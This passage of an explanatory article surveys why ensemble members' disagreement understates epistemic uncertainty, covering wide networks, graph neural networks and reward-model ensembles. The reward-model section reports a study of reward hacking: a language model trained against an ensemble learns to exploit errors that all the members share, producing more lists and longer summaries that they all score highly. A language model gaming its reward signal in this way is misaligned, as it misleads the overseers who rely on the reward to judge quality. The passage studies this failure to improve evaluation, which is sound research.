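Here f₀ is the member's function before training, X and y are the training inputs and outcomes, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is the same for every member, so the members differ only through f₀. Dividing every f₀ by ten would cut the variance among members to 1% of its original value, even with the same data. Networks of ordinary width adjust their features during training, so the formula only approximates their behavior.

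### Members that learn the same hedge

Young's other theorem concerns networks trained across many tasks. Such a network takes a whole small dataset as input and predicts the answer to a new query. After training on many such tasks, it can handle a new dataset without further training.

In the noisy two-region problem, every task has its own hidden bit J. A network cannot infer J from the coin flips it receives, so it gets the best average log score by predicting 1/2. Every well-trained member approaches this prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero. If the members were instead drawn from the posterior, half would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, and their mutual information would be the correct 0.368 nats.

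Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Averaged over ten repeats, their mutual information was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The correct value was 0.368 nats throughout, about a thousand times the final figure. The early figure was closer only by accident, because it came from the random starting weights.

Without data from region 1, no forecast can do better than 1/2, and the trained ensemble's forecast was nearly that good. No calibration test or proper scoring rule would therefore reveal that disagreement between the members was missing.

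The theorem assumes there is one best predictor and training brings every member to it. A deep ensemble trained on a single dataset does not meet this condition and is closer to the linear result. Young suggests that practical ensembles, with limited training and early stopping, fall between the cases the two theorems describe. This is plausible, but it is inferred from two extreme cases rather than measured in large networks.

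Agreement between members can also be correct. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies cases in which unlimited data determine the function but not the weights. Swapping two hidden units, or splitting one unit's contribution among several, leaves the predictions unchanged. Members with quite different weights should then agree, because nothing about the function remains unknown. For a network with one hidden layer of exactly the right size, Rügamer shows that the posterior with unlimited data has the same form as the distribution of a deep ensemble's members.

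### Wider networks disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes how averaging reduces disagreement. Suppose a large ensemble has ten members, each of which is itself an ensemble of M networks. Averaging M networks divides their variance by M, so ensembles of 64 disagree only 1/64 as much as single networks do.

Kirsch demonstrated this with groups of networks trained on four noisy points from a sine curve. As the groups grew from 1 network to 64, the disagreement between them faded, even far from the data, but the individual networks still disagreed as much as before. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement, splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them, and averaging moves disagreement from the first part to the second.

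Mutual information between groups of networks also fell as the groups grew when Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups and tested them on house numbers from SVHN. It also became slightly worse at separating the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Some of the fall occurs simply because larger groups leave fewer predictions to compare. The 24 networks make 24 groups of one but only two groups of 12, and two predictions have less room to vary than 24.

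Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network contains an implicit ensemble. Each layer sums the contributions of many units, and the sum may hide their differences, as averaging does in an explicit ensemble. On MNIST, the mutual information of ensembles of ten networks fell as the networks became wider, although accuracy hardly changed. Mutual information also fell on ambiguous digits and on pictures of clothing, which were unlike the training data.

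Kirsch also argues from the theory of infinitely wide networks that ensemble members all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. The formula for f_∞ contradicts this, because each member keeps a contribution from its own f₀. Infinitely wide members agree only if their outputs before training are zero or shrink towards zero, as in the random-feature models of Dern and colleagues. The fall in disagreement that Kirsch measured may therefore depend partly on how the starting outputs were scaled.

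If disagreement is hidden inside a wide network, it might be recoverable. Kirsch took one of the widest MNIST networks and searched for ten sets of masks, each of which selected part of its weights. The search rewarded masks that differed from one another and penalised errors on the training set. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But because the search rewarded difference, it may have created some of the disagreement it found. The entropy of the subnetworks' average prediction was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

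For large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks normally average information from different parts of an image before choosing a class. Kirsch removed that step and treated the prediction from each part as a separate member. Among the images left after setting aside the least certain ones, some extracted ensembles had better accuracy and NLL than the original network, but worse calibration. Rescaling with a temperature helped the original network most. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they do not prove the hypothesis. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still list as an open question whether anyone can counteract the collapse without using as much computation as a full ensemble.

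Disagreement shrinks at different rates in different settings. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that uncertainty estimates from ensembles and Bayesian methods follow predictable curves as models and datasets grow. They conclude that even large datasets usually leave too much epistemic uncertainty to ignore. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply that such curves describe only the part of the uncertainty that disagreement can reveal. At the rates they measured in language models, a tenfold increase in size would leave between 63% and 83% of the disagreement.

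### Graph neural networks

Ensemble members may also agree for reasons other than network size. A graph neural network works on connected nodes, such as the junctions of a road network, and each layer combines a node's information with that of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* reports that separately trained graph neural networks hardly disagree.

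The study tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets, six of which are in the table. The last column gives the factor by which the ensemble raised the probability (or probability density) of the correct answers, calculated from the difference in NLL.

| Dataset | Task | NLL, one network | NLL, ensemble | Gain in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
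| Tolokers2 | Classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV | Classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Artnetviews | Regression | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| Chameleon | Regression | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% |
| QM9, 5% sample | Regression | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |

According to the study, the usual gain on image benchmarks is about 20%. The gain in regression was small, and most of it came from a better average prediction. On Artnetviews and QM9, combining the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member gave almost the same negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the full ensemble.

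Disagreement did not increase on shifted data. The networks were trained on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes with densely connected ones. On Artnetviews, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet the ensemble raised the likelihood by less than 3% over a single network (a fall in NLL of less than 0.03). On Tolokers2, the gain was below 1%.

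Results on a seventh dataset, PEMS, suggest that members can disagree little even when there is more to learn. The task is to estimate traffic speeds on roads without sensors. The ensemble's NLL was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same Gaussian everywhere and the 0.98 from a Gaussian process designed for graphs. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, while the Gaussian process's uncertainty was higher away from the sensors.

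The study's explanation is that combining information from neighbours smooths the predictions. All members fit the training nodes, so they agree there. If predictions also change little between neighbours, the members cannot differ much elsewhere. To make this precise, the researchers define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of (f_i − f_j)² over all connected pairs of nodes. Suppose every member fits the training nodes exactly. Let ρ be an upper limit on the members' average energy, and let E_min be the lowest energy among all predictions that fit the training labels.

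The members' average energy equals the energy of the ensemble mean plus the average energy of the members' deviations from it. Since the mean also fits the labels, its energy is at least E_min, so at most ρ − E_min is left for the deviations. The deviations are zero at the training nodes, and for such deviations the energy is at least λ times the sum of their squares, where λ is a positive number that depends on how well the other nodes connect to the training nodes. The total variance therefore satisfies

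$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

In a row of three nodes with labels of 0 and 2 at the ends, a member that predicts b for the middle node has energy b² + (2 − b)². The minimum energy is 2, at b = 1, and λ is also 2. If the members' average energy is at most 2.5, the variance of their predictions for the middle node is at most 0.25, however little information the data contain about that node.

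Chameleon fits this explanation, since its connected nodes often have quite different values and it had the largest gain. But a Bayesian graph network with the same kind of layers had an NLL of 1.32 on PEMS, so smoothing alone does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates. The theorem applies only to predictions about nodes, not to tasks such as MolHIV and QM9, where each prediction is about a whole graph.

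### Members that share a pretrained model

Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model all begin with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

An early test of the consequences used reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. A language model trained to earn high scores may learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better responses, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could help if its members make different errors.

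Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar data. But reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed too readily on the responses that one of them scored highest, while models from other copies scored those responses clearly lower.

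The team then used ensembles of five to choose the best of many sampled summaries. A larger reward model scored each chosen summary against one the language model produced without this selection. The chosen summary scored higher 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different pretrained copies, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% with an average single reward model. Sharing a pretrained copy therefore removed more than half of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

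Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from the average, to penalise responses on which the members disagreed. This rarely did better than the plain average, apart from a slight advantage for smaller models on the summarisation task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging.

Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. About 8% of the responses in the human preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the language model wrote lists about half the time. Its summaries also doubled in length. All the members gave these responses high scores, so the problem did not show up as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training led the language model to write responses unlike those in the preference data, and that every reward model extrapolated to them in the same wrong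 way.

A little algebra explains why. Write the score of member m as the true value r plus an error s that all members share and an error e_m of its own. Its difference from the average score is

$$(r + s + e_m) - (r + s + \bar e) = e_m - \bar e$$

An error that all members share does not show up as disagreement, because it cancels when their outputs are compared. If a response deserves a score of 2 and three members give it 7, 8 and 9, their scores differ by about 1 but are wrong by about 6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same conclusion for models that act as judges, where disagreement can reveal errors specific to one judge but not errors that all of them make.

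Ensembles remain the main way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and in some designs the members share almost all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on one copy of Gemma, a small language model from Google. They differ only in their final layers, which have 2,048 trainable weights each. The models still disagreed on four sets of test responses, and the paper interprets this disagreement as meaningful variation in learned preferences. The disagreement alone cannot establish this, because differences in the final layers' starting weights can also survive training if the data don't cover every direction in the layer's input space or if training stops early.

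Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement a shared history removes. They trained small character-level language models for a total of T steps' worth of text, letting the members share the first part, b, and then continue separately on the remaining text in different orders. Compared with independent runs, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

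Sharing the first 1% of training reduces disagreement by about 11%, sharing the first 10% reduces it by 31%, and sharing half reduces it by 63%. When members split 62.5% of the way through training, those that then trained only low-rank adapters disagreed half to a quarter as much as those that updated all their weights. The formula leaves about 30% of the original disagreement at that point, so the adapters kept only about 8% to 15%. Raising the adapters' rank did not close the gap. These are small models, and the formula may not hold at larger scales.

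Using different language models avoids a shared starting point. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds the disagreement in meaning between several models' answers to the variation among one model's repeated answers. The combination identified unreliable answers better than the variation within one model alone, and it doesn't need access to the models' weights. But according to the paper, models with similar pretraining data or designs can still understate the uncertainty, and disagreement is misleading when a question has several different correct answers.

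### When the ranking is right and the size is wrong

Disagreement of the wrong size may still rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. In the linear model, the ensemble's variance differs from the posterior's by the same factor at every query. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the query (0.6, 0.8) has a variance of 0.0064 in the ensemble and 0.64 in the posterior, while (0, 1) has 0.01 and 1, so the second query is more uncertain under both. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks became slightly better at separating digits from clothing even as their mutual information fell. However, Kirsch also cites work by Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath in which out-of-distribution detection became much worse on CIFAR-10.

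A correct ranking is enough for choosing which examples to label next or sending the least certain 5% of cases to an expert, but not for dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If the noise variance at the query (0, 1) is 0.1, the ensemble attributes 9% of the total variance to epistemic uncertainty, when the correct share is 91%. The user would wrongly conclude that more data could hardly reduce the uncertainty.

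JUCAL uses held-out examples to rescale the disagreement, which can correct its size only if those examples extend in directions that the training data don't cover. If every available input is a multiple of (1, 0), the held-out examples contain no more information about w₂ than the training examples. Randomised priors instead base the size of the disagreement on a stated assumption about the problem, which the user still has to justify.

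Neither remedy helps with errors that all the members share. In *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that current methods miss important parts of epistemic uncertainty, above all model bias. The reward models that all favoured longer summaries had such a bias, and rescaling their disagreement would not have revealed it.
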